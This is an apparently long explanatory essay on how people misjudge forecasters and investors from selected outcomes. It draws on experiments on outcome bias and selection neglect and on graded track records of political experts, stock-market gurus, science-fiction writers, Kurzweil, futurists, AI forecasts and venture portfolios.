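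Participants in the two studies differed sharply on whether outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students, and seven said outcomes should not count, yet their ratings still followed the outcomes. In the online study only 44 people took that view, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that the outcome should definitely count. Those 44 still rated the successful decision 0.75 points higher, so agreeing with the principle did not stop them from judging by outcome. The rest had not accepted the principle, so they were not contradicting themselves. Some may have taken the question to be about how things went, or thought that a failed operation reveals something about the decision despite the stated odds.

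The effect on a person's reputation can also be small. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 25 students who thought outcomes were irrelevant to competence predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. A good outcome raised the prediction by 3.4 points. One bad case does some damage to a reputation, but an audience that hears only about bad cases is influenced in the same direction each time.

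### Evidence that people never see

People don't see most of a famous person's record, so they have to judge the whole from a part that someone else picked. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested a simple version of this problem at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more of the numbers, favouring those on the same side of 100 as the guess. After a guess of "above", it showed all the other numbers above 100, and it added lower ones only if it would otherwise have shown fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

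In one round, the participant saw the numbers 150, 110, 150 and 110. Each of the two missing numbers had to be 50, 70 or 90, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. A participant who forgot about the missing numbers would answer 130, the average of the four visible ones. The median answer among the 74 people in this group was 120. Another 38 people did the same task with a 70 displayed for each missing number, and their median answer was 110.

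An estimate could earn up to €18, but the payment fell so steeply with the error that an answer of 120 earned nothing in that round. Enke measured the error on a scale where 0 means full allowance for the missing numbers and 1 means none, and the average over eight rounds was 0.49. In this group and two similar ones, about half of the participants answered consistently, and 87% of those either made the full correction or ignored the missing numbers completely.

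Enke tested whether people simply find selection hard to reason about by having the computer choose at random which numbers to show, which made them a fair sample. The computer drew eight numbers and showed four, so the best guess for each missing number was 100. Filling in 100 pulls the estimate towards the general average, which is also sensible when judging a person by a short record. A large share of participants still averaged only the four numbers they saw. When Enke asked other people directly for the average of numbers that were all above 100, almost 80% got it right. This suggests that people could do the sum but did not think of the missing numbers in the main task.

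The task was much easier than real life in one way, because participants knew how many numbers were missing and why, while someone reading about a pundit's successes knows neither. It was harder in another way, because participants had no reason to distrust a computer in a laboratory, whereas most people know that advertisers show off their best products.

Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that investment companies mostly advertise their better-performing funds, with the median advertised fund ranking between the 79th and 100th percentile for performance. In a controlled experiment, novice investors and financial professionals both treated the advertised returns as typical of the company's funds, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious.

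Such an advertisement can result from luck alone. If a company runs 20 funds, and each independently has an even chance of beating the market in any year, a given fund beats it five years running with probability 1/32. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47%. Almost half of such companies could therefore advertise a fund with a perfect five-year record without having any skill. Koehler and Mercer's experiment tested how people respond to advertisements, so it can't show how much money real investors lose by making this mistake.

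Evidence can also be selected without anyone trying to impress. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), people played an investment game in which they could learn from other players' results. Those players had invested only in projects that looked good to them, so the visible results were better than the average project would have produced, and participants became too optimistic. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated, presumably because good investors avoid more of the bad projects, whose results then never appear. It was milder when the players' information was more alike. A would-be founder who learns from other people's companies has a similar problem, because the ideas that sensible people abandoned early left no results.

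### Backing the top scorer

Even when people see every result, the person with the best results may not be the most skilled. Denrell and Liu (2012) described conditions in which the very top performers are, on average, less skilled than the people just below them. This can happen when luck affects some people's results more than others' and the audience can't tell which people it affects more.

Suppose 1,000 people play ten rounds of a game. Half are skilled and win a round 70% of the time, and the other half win 30% of the time. For half of each group the rounds are independent. For the others, success snowballs completely, so whoever wins the first round wins all ten and whoever loses it loses all ten. The results come out like this:

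| Final score | Skilled players | Unskilled players | Share who are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wins | 182 | 75 | 71% |
| 8 or 9 wins | 89 | fewer than 1 | over 99% |

Ten wins out of ten usually means that one early win led to all the rest. Players whose wins build on each other this way cannot finish with eight or nine, so anyone with that score must have won each of those rounds separately. If no player's early wins led to later ones, the players with ten wins would be the most skilled group, as common sense suggests.

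Differences in risk-taking can also make the most successful people worse on average than moderately successful ones. Suppose 1,000 careful investors have normally distributed scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 gamblers have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. About 24 people will score above 4, and all but one or two of them will be gamblers. Careful investors will make up 69% of those who score between 1 and 2. Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in their laboratory experiments.

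Denrell and Liu also tested whether people recognize this. Participants tended to back the players with the most extreme success, even though they had money at stake. The experiment can't show how common the problem is outside the laboratory, because that depends on how unevenly luck and risk are spread in a given field. The experiment fits venture investing better than chess, because an investor whose first success brings in the best start-ups is in something like the snowballing group, while a chess player has to win each game separately.

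For the same reason, an early failure sometimes counts in a person's favour. Denrell and colleagues imagine two venture capital managers whose funds are worth the same after six years. Robin had a hit in her first three years, which made her well known and brought her promising start-ups. She continued to do well. Grace's early investments all failed, so she had a poorer set of start-ups to choose from, but several of her later choices succeeded.

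Whether Grace deserves more credit than Robin depends on how much an early failure lowers a weak manager's chance of succeeding next. In the earlier example, strong managers at first succeed 60% of the time and weak ones 40%, and a weak manager who has failed succeeds next only 5% of the time. Grace would then be the better choice. If weak managers instead succeed 20% of the time after a failure, her chance of being strong is 62.5%, slightly below Robin's 64%. If they succeed 30% of the time, her chance is 53%.

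The logic can also count against a "one-hit wonder". Suppose that after an early success, 95% of strong managers succeed again but only 50% of weak ones do, while after an early failure, 90% of the strong and 95% of the weak fail again. Someone who succeeds and then fails has a 13% chance of being strong, against 39% for someone who fails twice. The manager who failed twice has the worse record but is three times as likely to be strong, because strong managers rarely fail after an early success.

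Denrell and colleagues found the underdog pattern in data from Music Lab, an experiment in which people downloaded songs from a website and some could see how often others had chosen each song. Among songs that ended with the same market share, those that had been unpopular at first were of higher quality than those that had been popular from the start. Songs can't try harder after a setback, so extra motivation doesn't explain this result, though it might for the hockey players. The result concerns what an evaluator ought to infer, and doesn't show how many real employers would choose Robin.

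### Rewarding whoever named the winner

People judging a forecast must also decide what counts as being right. Jay Naborn and Jonathan Bogard (2025) ran fifteen studies on this, published in the Journal of Marketing Research. In one, 164 people from an online labour market compared two pundits. One had predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points, and the other that Jones would win by 1 point. Smith won by 3. The first pundit picked the winner but was wrong by 6 points, while the second picked the loser but was wrong by only 4. Participants preferred the first pundit, by a little over half a standard deviation.

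Researchers who score forecasts usually care about the size of the error. This makes sense because naming the winner of a close race is weak evidence of skill. Suppose the errors in a careful forecaster's predicted margins have a standard deviation of 5 points and a sloppy forecaster's 10 points, and a candidate wins by 2. The careful forecaster will name the winner 66% of the time and the sloppy one 58%, so a correct call multiplies the odds that a forecaster is the careful one by only 1.13. The careful forecaster will come within 4 points of the true margin 58% of the time and the sloppy one 31%, so a forecast that close multiplies the odds by about 1.85.

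Naborn and Bogard used real forecasts of American football games to test whether people are wrong to prefer forecasters who named the winner. In a simulated tournament, those forecasters were about 4% less likely to name the winner of the next game than forecasters who had made the smaller error. This supports the researchers' view that the preference can be a mistake, but the difference is small.

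One of the fifteen studies tried to remove the role of skill. Participants read about an election between two candidates, Winters and Lester. Two weeks beforehand, there was a 60% chance of rain on election day in the area where most of Winters's supporters lived, and many of them would stay at home if it rained. One forecaster predicted that Winters would win by 9 points, and the other that Lester would win by 1. It didn't rain, and Winters won by 2. Participants gave a higher rating to the forecaster who had picked Winters, even though the weather had largely decided who won.

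In May 2026 the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the work on his blog, and some readers disagreed with its conclusion. One pointed out that participants in the rain study did not know whether the two forecasters had taken the weather into account. Without that information, it is hard to say no skill was involved, since the forecaster who named Winters might have had good reason to expect a dry day. Another found it odd to call people mistaken when the researchers' model may not match how people think about forecasts. In a longer comment, a reader made fun of social scientists for turning every way of judging into a bias with its own name, although Naborn and Bogard grant that the winner is often what matters most.

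The readers have a point, because participants asked to evaluate two predictions could have been choosing the more useful one or the forecaster to trust next time. Someone who had bet on the election would have wanted the first pundit's prediction, however large its error. Naborn and Bogard's own data fit this reading. They told 443 people about two sports fans' predictions of either the final score or the score at half-time, when being ahead matters less. The preference for the fan who had named the leading team was weaker for half-time. People were weighing what mattered to them in the situation, which isn't a sign of confusion.

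The objection matters less to someone deciding whom to believe in future, because a prediction can be useful by luck, as in the rain study. Rain was more likely than not when the two forecasters made their predictions, so predicting a narrow win for Lester was reasonable, even though the day turned out dry. Participants were right if they meant only that the other forecast had turned out better, but if they would also rather follow that forecaster in the next election, they were giving credit for luck with the weather.

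People's preference for being right also extends beyond picking winners. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people preferred predictions with a better chance of being exactly right, even at the risk of larger errors. People with this preference will remember that a pundit once got a number exactly right and forget how far off the pundit usually is.

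### Whether pay, practice or a visible denominator helps

Paying people for accuracy does not remove the error. Enke paid participants for accuracy, and they still made only about half of the necessary correction on average. The experiment had no unpaid group, so it can't show whether payment reduced the error. Naborn and Bogard also found the preference for winner-pickers when participants had a financial reason to choose well.

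Practice did not help in Enke's laboratory either. A group of 75 people first made six extra estimates, and after every two they saw their own answers, the correct answers and what they would have earned. They then did no better than the people who had no practice. The feedback may have been too limited, because it showed them that they were wrong but not that the missing numbers were the reason. People usually get even less feedback outside the laboratory. Television viewers, for example, are not normally told how accurate last year's pundits were.

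The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. Naborn and Bogard found that experts were less drawn to winner-pickers than laypeople were, and Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that senior medical staff show less outcome bias. But fund advertisements misled financial professionals just as they misled novices, and an expert who knows how to score a forecast may still not notice which forecasts are missing.

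Showing people the missing cases works best. When Enke's computer displayed a stand-in for each hidden number, 80% of participants answered as if they had made the full correction, though they no longer had to remember anything. A reminder also helped. When Enke added a one-line hint to the instructions and the decision screen, telling 72 people to pay attention to the numbers the computer wasn't showing, the average error on the 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Making the sums easier had a similar effect, even though allowing for the missing numbers was no easier. People seem more likely to forget missing information when they are busy with the information in front of them.

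Koehler and Mercer got a comparable result with advertisements for a large, well-known company. A simple cue about the full set of funds corrected the error, and people who reasoned better about statistics also did better. General warnings are less effective. The standard disclosure in American fund advertisements does little to stop people from chasing past returns, though a strongly worded one has some success.

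These remedies depend on someone knowing the total number of results, including the unseen ones. Enke's participants knew that there were six numbers, and a fund company knows how many funds it runs. Hardly anyone knows how many predictions a famous pundit has made, so viewers who are reminded to ask about the others will rarely be able to find out how many there were.

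## Pundits and futurists graded on whole sets of predictions

A few researchers have graded every prediction they could collect from a person or group, including forgotten ones. In the largest such study, Tetlock asked 284 experts questions about politics and economics, waited for the outcomes, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a paper he co-wrote, describes subjects ranging from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the risk of war between countries. The project ran for almost twenty years, according to Collins's notes on the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*.

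### Political experts

Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes to show how likely they thought each one was. Because Tetlock chose the questions, the experts could not pick easy ones or leave out answers that turned out wrong.

Published counts of the predictions differ. Gardner and Tetlock give 28,000 in Cato Unbound, while CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) gives 82,361. The larger figure probably counts each prediction's three outcome probabilities separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

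The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that people without the expertise did worse than the experts, so their knowledge did help the experts. But a forecaster who knows a good deal can still score badly by being too sure.

Suppose an expert always gives 80% to one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the others, and the favoured outcome happens half the time, well above the one in three expected from blind guessing. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the three probabilities and the results (1 for the outcome that happened, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The expert scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong, or 0.76 on average. Giving every outcome one third scores 0.67. If things stay the same half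 the time, always giving 50% to no change and 25% to each of the two kinds of change scores 0.625 on average.

Forecasters with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their less prominent colleagues, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. Tetlock also found that "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, did worse than "foxes", who draw on many. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own field.

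Overconfidence may explain part of the link between fame and poor forecasting. Tetlock writes, in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight". In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he imagines two experts on Saudi Arabia. One predicts a fundamentalist coup, and the other weighs the forces for and against stability and concludes that little will probably change. He thinks a broadcaster would obviously pick the first. The link is a tendency across a group, so it is only a weak reason to distrust any particular famous expert.

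Even Gardner and Tetlock open their essay *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) with a selected case. It is The Economist's annual forecast for 2011, which gave no hint of the uprisings in the Middle East or the Japanese earthquake. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita objected in *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that one good or bad year doesn't show how often the magazine is right compared with other forecasters. Gardner and Tetlock make the same argument later in their essay, when they call for tournaments.

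### Stock-market gurus

Tetlock reported on groups, whereas CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research* (2026) grades commentators by name. Between 2005 and 2012, Steve LeCompte, the firm's founder, collected 6,582 public forecasts about the American stock market by 68 "gurus", some from archives going back to 1998. He left out forecasts that were too vague to grade and compared the rest with the market's normal rise, which he put at about 4% over six months. If a guru told investors to be bullish for six months and the S&P 500 share index rose by only 1%, he marked the call wrong.

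The gurus were right 46.9% of the time, and only eight of the 68 reached 60%. David Nassar, who writes about day trading, had the highest score, 68%. Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?* reports that he made only 44 of the graded forecasts, all within 18 months. If 68 people each made 44 independent calls with a 47% chance of success, there is about a 22% chance that at least one would do as well as Nassar.

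Ken Fisher was right on 66% of 120 forecasts, and luck alone is a poor explanation for that record. But CXO Advisory warns that a guru's consecutive forecasts often rest on the same information, so his 120 forecasts may amount to far fewer independent ones. It also notes that someone who is always bullish will look good in a rising market.

The firm's new tally measures this second effect. By 2 December 2026 it had counted 1,222 predictions made since 2022, of which 42% were right. Someone who always predicted a rise on the same dates would have been right 62% of the time, and someone who always predicted a fall would have been right 23% of the time. The 21 gurus with enough predictions to be graded made 1,046, about 47% of them bullish. Someone who made the same mix of predictions at random would have been right about 41% of the time. The gurus were also right 41% of the time (431 predictions),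 so as a group they showed no skill at choosing when to be bullish.

Eight of the 21 also have a score from the old tally. Those who did better then have tended to do better since 2022, with a correlation of about 0.6, although eight people are too few to measure it well. The correlation may not reflect skill at timing either. Steve Saville and Steven Jon Kaplan had the lowest old scores of the eight, and at least 87% of each man's calls since 2022 have been bearish, in a market that mostly rose.

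Individual rankings also depend heavily on the grading rule. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, accepted LeCompte's verdict on each forecast but gave more weight to long-range and specific forecasts. A specific forecast for more than nine months ahead counted eight times as much as a vague one for the next few weeks. John Buckingham, with only 17 forecasts, rose from 11th place to first, Fisher fell from second to ninth, and Peter Eliades rose from 63rd to 34th. The same people remained near the bottom, and most gurus still did no better than chance.

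Roubini, the economist who predicted the 2008 crisis, is not among the 68. Lundquist and Stekler (2011), in *The Forecasting Performance of Business Economists During the Great Recession*, write that he had been predicting such a decline for years and that his timing was wrong. They don't list his earlier warnings, so we can't calculate his hit rate from their paper. But a warning repeated every year will be right when a recession comes.

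Roubini's warning did set him apart from other economists. Lundquist and Stekler collected 231 published statements about the economy from the Wall Street Journal for 2007 and 2008, and scored each from −1 (deep recession) to +1 (strong growth). The average forecast did not fall below −0.5, the level that indicated a recession, until January 2008, a month after the recession had begun. Their 2007 sample came from articles containing the word "recession", which should have included more pessimists than usual. Monthly averages can hide individuals who predicted the recession, but most economists did not predict it. How much credit Roubini deserves for warning early depends on who was listening. A family deciding whether to take on a large mortgage in 2005 could have used the warning, but an investor who sold all their shares in 2004 would have missed three years of gains.

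### Three science-fiction writers

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, without picking only those who are "famous because they got some big things right". He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. If nobody can predict the long-run future, there is little reason to act on such an argument. Karnofsky commissioned a study from Arb Research, a small consultancy, to answer Cowen, and describes it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

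Karnofsky needed people who had made many predictions about technology but were famous for something else. He vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", looked it up, and found Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Before choosing them, he skimmed a few articles to check that their predictions were relevant. He says he did not try the exercise on anyone else and discard the results. Arb graded only their nonfiction.

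This answers most of Cowen's worry, but perhaps not all of it. Readers may have forgotten science-fiction writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly. If so, the Big Three are still famous partly because they were roughly right.

Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions with software and by hand. Its graders marked each prediction correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most had no date, so Arb usually assumed the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The graders also rated difficulty from 1 to 5:

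1. already generally known
2. the consensus of experts
3. speculative but in line with a trend
4. above the trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

Karnofsky's main figures cover predictions made 30 or more years ahead, and he counts predictions rated 4 or 5 as difficult. The hit rates leave out ambiguous cases and near misses.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate, difficult predictions |
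|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

The overall rates are too close to rank the three men with any confidence, because Asimov and Heinlein each have 60 or fewer clear results. The difference is in the difficult predictions, where Heinlein got one of 17 right. On the easier ones, he and Asimov each got about 42% right.

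Asimov's best predictions are striking. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though plans for a manned expedition would be under way. He wrongly predicted ground vehicles that would travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky finds Clarke's successes less impressive, since many of them amount to saying that progress would not be very exciting. Some of Heinlein's predictions were almost impossible to get wrong, such as that there would be no time travel.

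The difficulty ratings also have a weakness. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their difficult predictions than on their easy ones, which is odd if the ratings measure how unlikely a prediction seemed at the time. The two men may have been at their best when they went against the trend. Hindsight may also have affected the ratings, because the graders knew what had happened and a detailed prediction looks more "prescient" after it has come true. People also disagreed about individual ratings. The graders first rated as difficult Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let a person do business from Bali as easily as from London. They later lowered the rating to 3, which Karnofsky thinks was a mistake.

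*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), Arb's own report, concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The work took about eight weeks. *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* describes an attempt to automate parts of it.

### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil, an inventor and author, has made dated predictions about technology for decades. At least four sets of graders have checked them, with very different results.

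| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% of grades true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| A second group of volunteers | the same 172 | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Volunteers in a follow-up | 105 for 2019 | 52% of grades flatly false |
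| Dan Luu | 59 for dates up to 2019 | 7% correct |

The 86% combines 115 predictions that Kurzweil counted as correct with 12 that he counted as essentially correct because they were only a year or two late. The volunteer gradings come from Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) and his 2020 follow-up, which both covered predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The last figure is from Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022.

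The graders used different lists. Luu used the version of Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86% figure. That list mixes predictions for 1985, 2009 and 2019, and nobody compiled it as a fair sample. Armstrong's volunteers graded one book's predictions for a single year, so it is clearer what their result covers. Results also depend on how graders treat late predictions, because a grader who allows a delay of a year or two will count more hits than one who goes by the date.

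Compound statements make a larger difference. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the books came true. Armstrong split some sentences into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional, and Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, but complained that the second was trivial. Suppose each of a futurist's sentences makes three claims, and each claim independently has an even chance of coming true. A grader who counts claims would find a hit rate of about 50%, while one who requires the whole sentence to be true would find about 12.5%.

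Many predictions were also too vague for graders to agree on. Luu excluded a prediction that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second, because Kurzweil didn't say what kind of calculation he meant. More than a tenth of the volunteers' grades for 2009 were "cannot decide". Kurzweil would naturally read his own vague wording more generously than a stranger would. Some of the disagreement may have come from the graders, though. One commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that the volunteers might not know how widespread some technologies already were.

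The remaining difficulty is how to count predictions graded "weakly true". Luu thinks that any prediction graded less than "true" is false as written, and criticises Karnofsky for combining "weakly true" with "true" when he called Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu also objects that Armstrong added up all the volunteers' grades even though some volunteers had skipped questions. In the follow-up, 12% of the grades were "true", but when Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

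Skipped questions can't have distorted the follow-up much, because its 34 volunteers gave 3,078 of a possible 3,570 grades, or 86%. Luu's averaging also lowers the share rated "false", to 32 of the 105 predictions, or 30%, compared with 52% of the individual grades. Averages move towards the middle when graders disagree, so most of the predictions end up between "true" and "false". The 3% is therefore not a fair estimate of how often Kurzweil was right, though Luu is correct that a share of grades isn't a share of predictions.

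All the outside graders agree that Kurzweil was right far less often than he claims. The two groups that graded his predictions for 2009 put him below 50% even when they counted weakly true predictions as correct, and his predictions for 2019 did much worse. Readers need to know the grading rules behind a percentage before using it.

### Professional futurists

Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so they were chosen for fame and not for success. Several had made no gradable predictions, and others, such as Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score. Besides Kurzweil, only two received a percentage above zero. Patrick Dixon scored 10% for his 1998 book *Futurewise*. Luu read the physicist Michio Kaku's 1997 book *Visions* from the beginning to somewhere in the middle, to avoid picking passages, and scored that part at 3%. Luu left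 out Kaku's statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome could make them false.

Luu found no good record on the list, added some better forecasters from memory, and admits that this could introduce bias. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right. Luu also praises 1990s memos in which Microsoft's leaders predicted the importance of the internet. Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subjects deeply and study their own mistakes, while poor ones apply one big idea to everything. That may be right, and it fits Tetlock's findings about hedgehogs. But Luu chose the successful group partly because its members had been right, so the comparison can't show how many people with deep knowledge predicted badly. Luu mentions one such person, Ballmer, whose remark about the iPhone is itself a selected case. The evidence for Yegge is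 better, because Luu reports that Yegge's predictions stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him.

Luu also roughly regrades Karnofsky's three writers, arguing that near misses are misses and that leaving them out makes the hit rates too high. Arb grouped near misses with ambiguous predictions, so an exact correction is impossible, but counting the whole group as wrong gives the lowest possible figures. Asimov falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40%, and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. Luu also doubts some of the hits. Arb had marked as clearly right a passage about computers in sport that was mostly questions, and another saying that something "may well" happen. Even after the correction for near misses, the three writers score far higher than Luu's futurists, but stricter grading of the futurists could explain the gap.

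Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* did better. A panel judged about 45% of its technical forecasts accurate, according to a 2002 paper that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy summarised. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he reads them as 90% to 95% sure of each forecast. On that reading, their Brier score would be between 0.45 and 0.50, about twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have got by giving every forecast a 45% chance.

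Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks that people often get 40% to 50% of interesting predictions right and then look foolish because they sounded certain. He and Muehlhauser could both be right, since one is judging the forecasts and the other the confidence behind them. The practical question is whether a 45% hit rate is good enough to act on. Karnofsky argues that if novelists' casual guesses do this well, careful forecasts of AI deserve to be taken seriously. The forecasts he relies on involved thousands of hours of research, and the forecasters had trained themselves in calibration. Luu replies that stating probabilities helps only if they come from real knowledge. In one of the models Karnofsky cites, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 runs from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing gets, and Luu regards the estimate of that price drop as a guess.

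### Forecasts of AI

Grading whole AI forecasts has become more common since Karnofsky wrote. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that describes, with figures, how AI might develop through the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already known for a successful forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says his earlier essay about the years up to 2026 reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it.

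AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario with what happened in 2025. Kokotajlo founded the project, so the authors were grading their own predictions. They estimated the pace of progress rather than a hit rate, with 100% meaning that progress kept exactly to the scenario's schedule. They put progress on the quantitative predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on schedule.

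The figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, with a median of 84%. They preferred to average by category, which gave a lower figure, and explained why. The result also depends on the benchmark. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 66% of the pace shown in their published graph, but that graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace in a corrected version. A critic would reasonably insist on using the published graph. One of the scenario's authors commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that they had started from too high an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research, which arguably made the grade for that forecast unfairly harsh.

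Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of AI forecasts for 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81%. *AI 2027* was also too high, predicting 85% by the middle of the year, when the best model scored 74.5%. It did better than the survey on revenue. It predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach a yearly rate of $18 billion, and the result was about $20 billion, whereas the respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Some of *AI 2027*'s qualitative successes were easy, as its authors admit. For example, it described AI companies writing down rules for their models' behaviour, which they were already doing when the scenario came out.

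The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record, also graded by its own authors. Each edition grades the previous year's predictions, and the 69 graded by 2026 include 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting only full hits gives a success rate of 48%, and giving half credit for partial hits raises it to 57%. Leaving out partial hits, as Karnofsky did with near misses, would give 59%.

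*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting artificial general intelligence by 2027, is harder to score as a percentage. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of its eight major predictions on track, two still open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade). Predictions that are on track haven't come true yet, so it would be premature to call this a hit rate of three in four. The grader states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to move the standard later.

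### Hit rates and difficulty

Bryan Caplan, an economist who settles arguments with bets, had won all 23 of them by the time Luu wrote. His record isn't directly comparable to Asimov's 44%, because Caplan mostly bets against people who have made wild claims and so usually takes the safe side. He was also lucky in a 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, which he won by one month. Betting this way shows good judgment about which claims are foolish, but it doesn't give early warning of large changes.

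A hit rate therefore means little without a base rate. For one-off predictions, the closest substitute is how likely informed people thought each one was at the time. If they gave each of ten predictions a 10% chance, the forecaster should expect one hit by luck, and the chance of getting four or more that way is only about 1.3%.

By the same calculation, the verdict on Asimov depends on how likely his predictions seemed at the time. He got 10 of his 21 difficult predictions right. If informed people in his day would have given each one a 20% chance, he would have done at least that well by luck only about 0.4% of the time. If they would have given each a 40% chance, the figure would be about 31%, and his record would be unremarkable. Nobody wrote those probabilities down, so the graders had to guess them decades later.

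Predictions also tend to succeed or fail together. If someone predicts steady progress in computer chips, and also makes predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software that depend on it, the whole set will tend to succeed or fail depending on whether chips improve on schedule. Counting each prediction separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

One way to measure a prediction's difficulty is to ask people what they expect before the outcome is known. A commenter on Armstrong's results had unintentionally recorded such expectations in high school, when they read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as it came out and marked in the margins whether they agreed with each prediction. One teenager's opinion is a poor substitute for the views of informed adults, but hindsight could not have affected those notes, whereas it could have affected the ratings from Arb's graders.

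## Venture investors: famous deals and whole portfolios

A hit rate is a better measure of a forecaster than of a venture capitalist. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies with money from pension funds, universities and other backers. Most of these stakes lose money, and the gains from a few cover the losses, so both admirers and critics can support their views with true stories.

Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 50 start-ups. One returns $100 million, four return $5 million each, ten return $1 million each and 35 return nothing. The total is $130 million, or 2.6 times the amount invested, although 70% of the investments were total losses. A second investor also puts $1 million into each of 50 start-ups, doubles the money on 30 and loses it all on the other 20. The total is $60 million, or 1.2 times the amount invested.

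| | First investor | Second investor |
|---|---|---|
| Total losses | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Investments that made a profit | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Return on the whole $50 million | 2.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Same, if the best deal had returned nothing | 0.6 times | 1.16 times |

The first investor looks worse than the second on a list of failures and on hit rate, which is 10% against 60%. Total return ranks the two correctly, because it measures what their backers got. But the first investor's return depends on a single company, so it doesn't reliably predict how the next fund will do.

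Equally skilled investors can get very different results by chance. Suppose many investors each back 50 companies, and the first investor's results give the odds for every company. Each company then has a 2% chance of returning a hundred times the stake, an 8% chance of returning five times, a 20% chance of returning the stake and a 70% chance of returning nothing. At these odds, 36% of the investors will have no hundredfold deal and will typically get back about 60 cents on the dollar. Another 37% will have exactly one, and the remaining 26% will have two or more and typically get back at least 4.6 times their money.

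If some investors are twice as likely to find a hundredfold deal, at 4% per company, they will find exactly one only 27% of the time, because they often find several. So having exactly one such deal makes it slightly more likely that a fund belongs to an ordinary investor.

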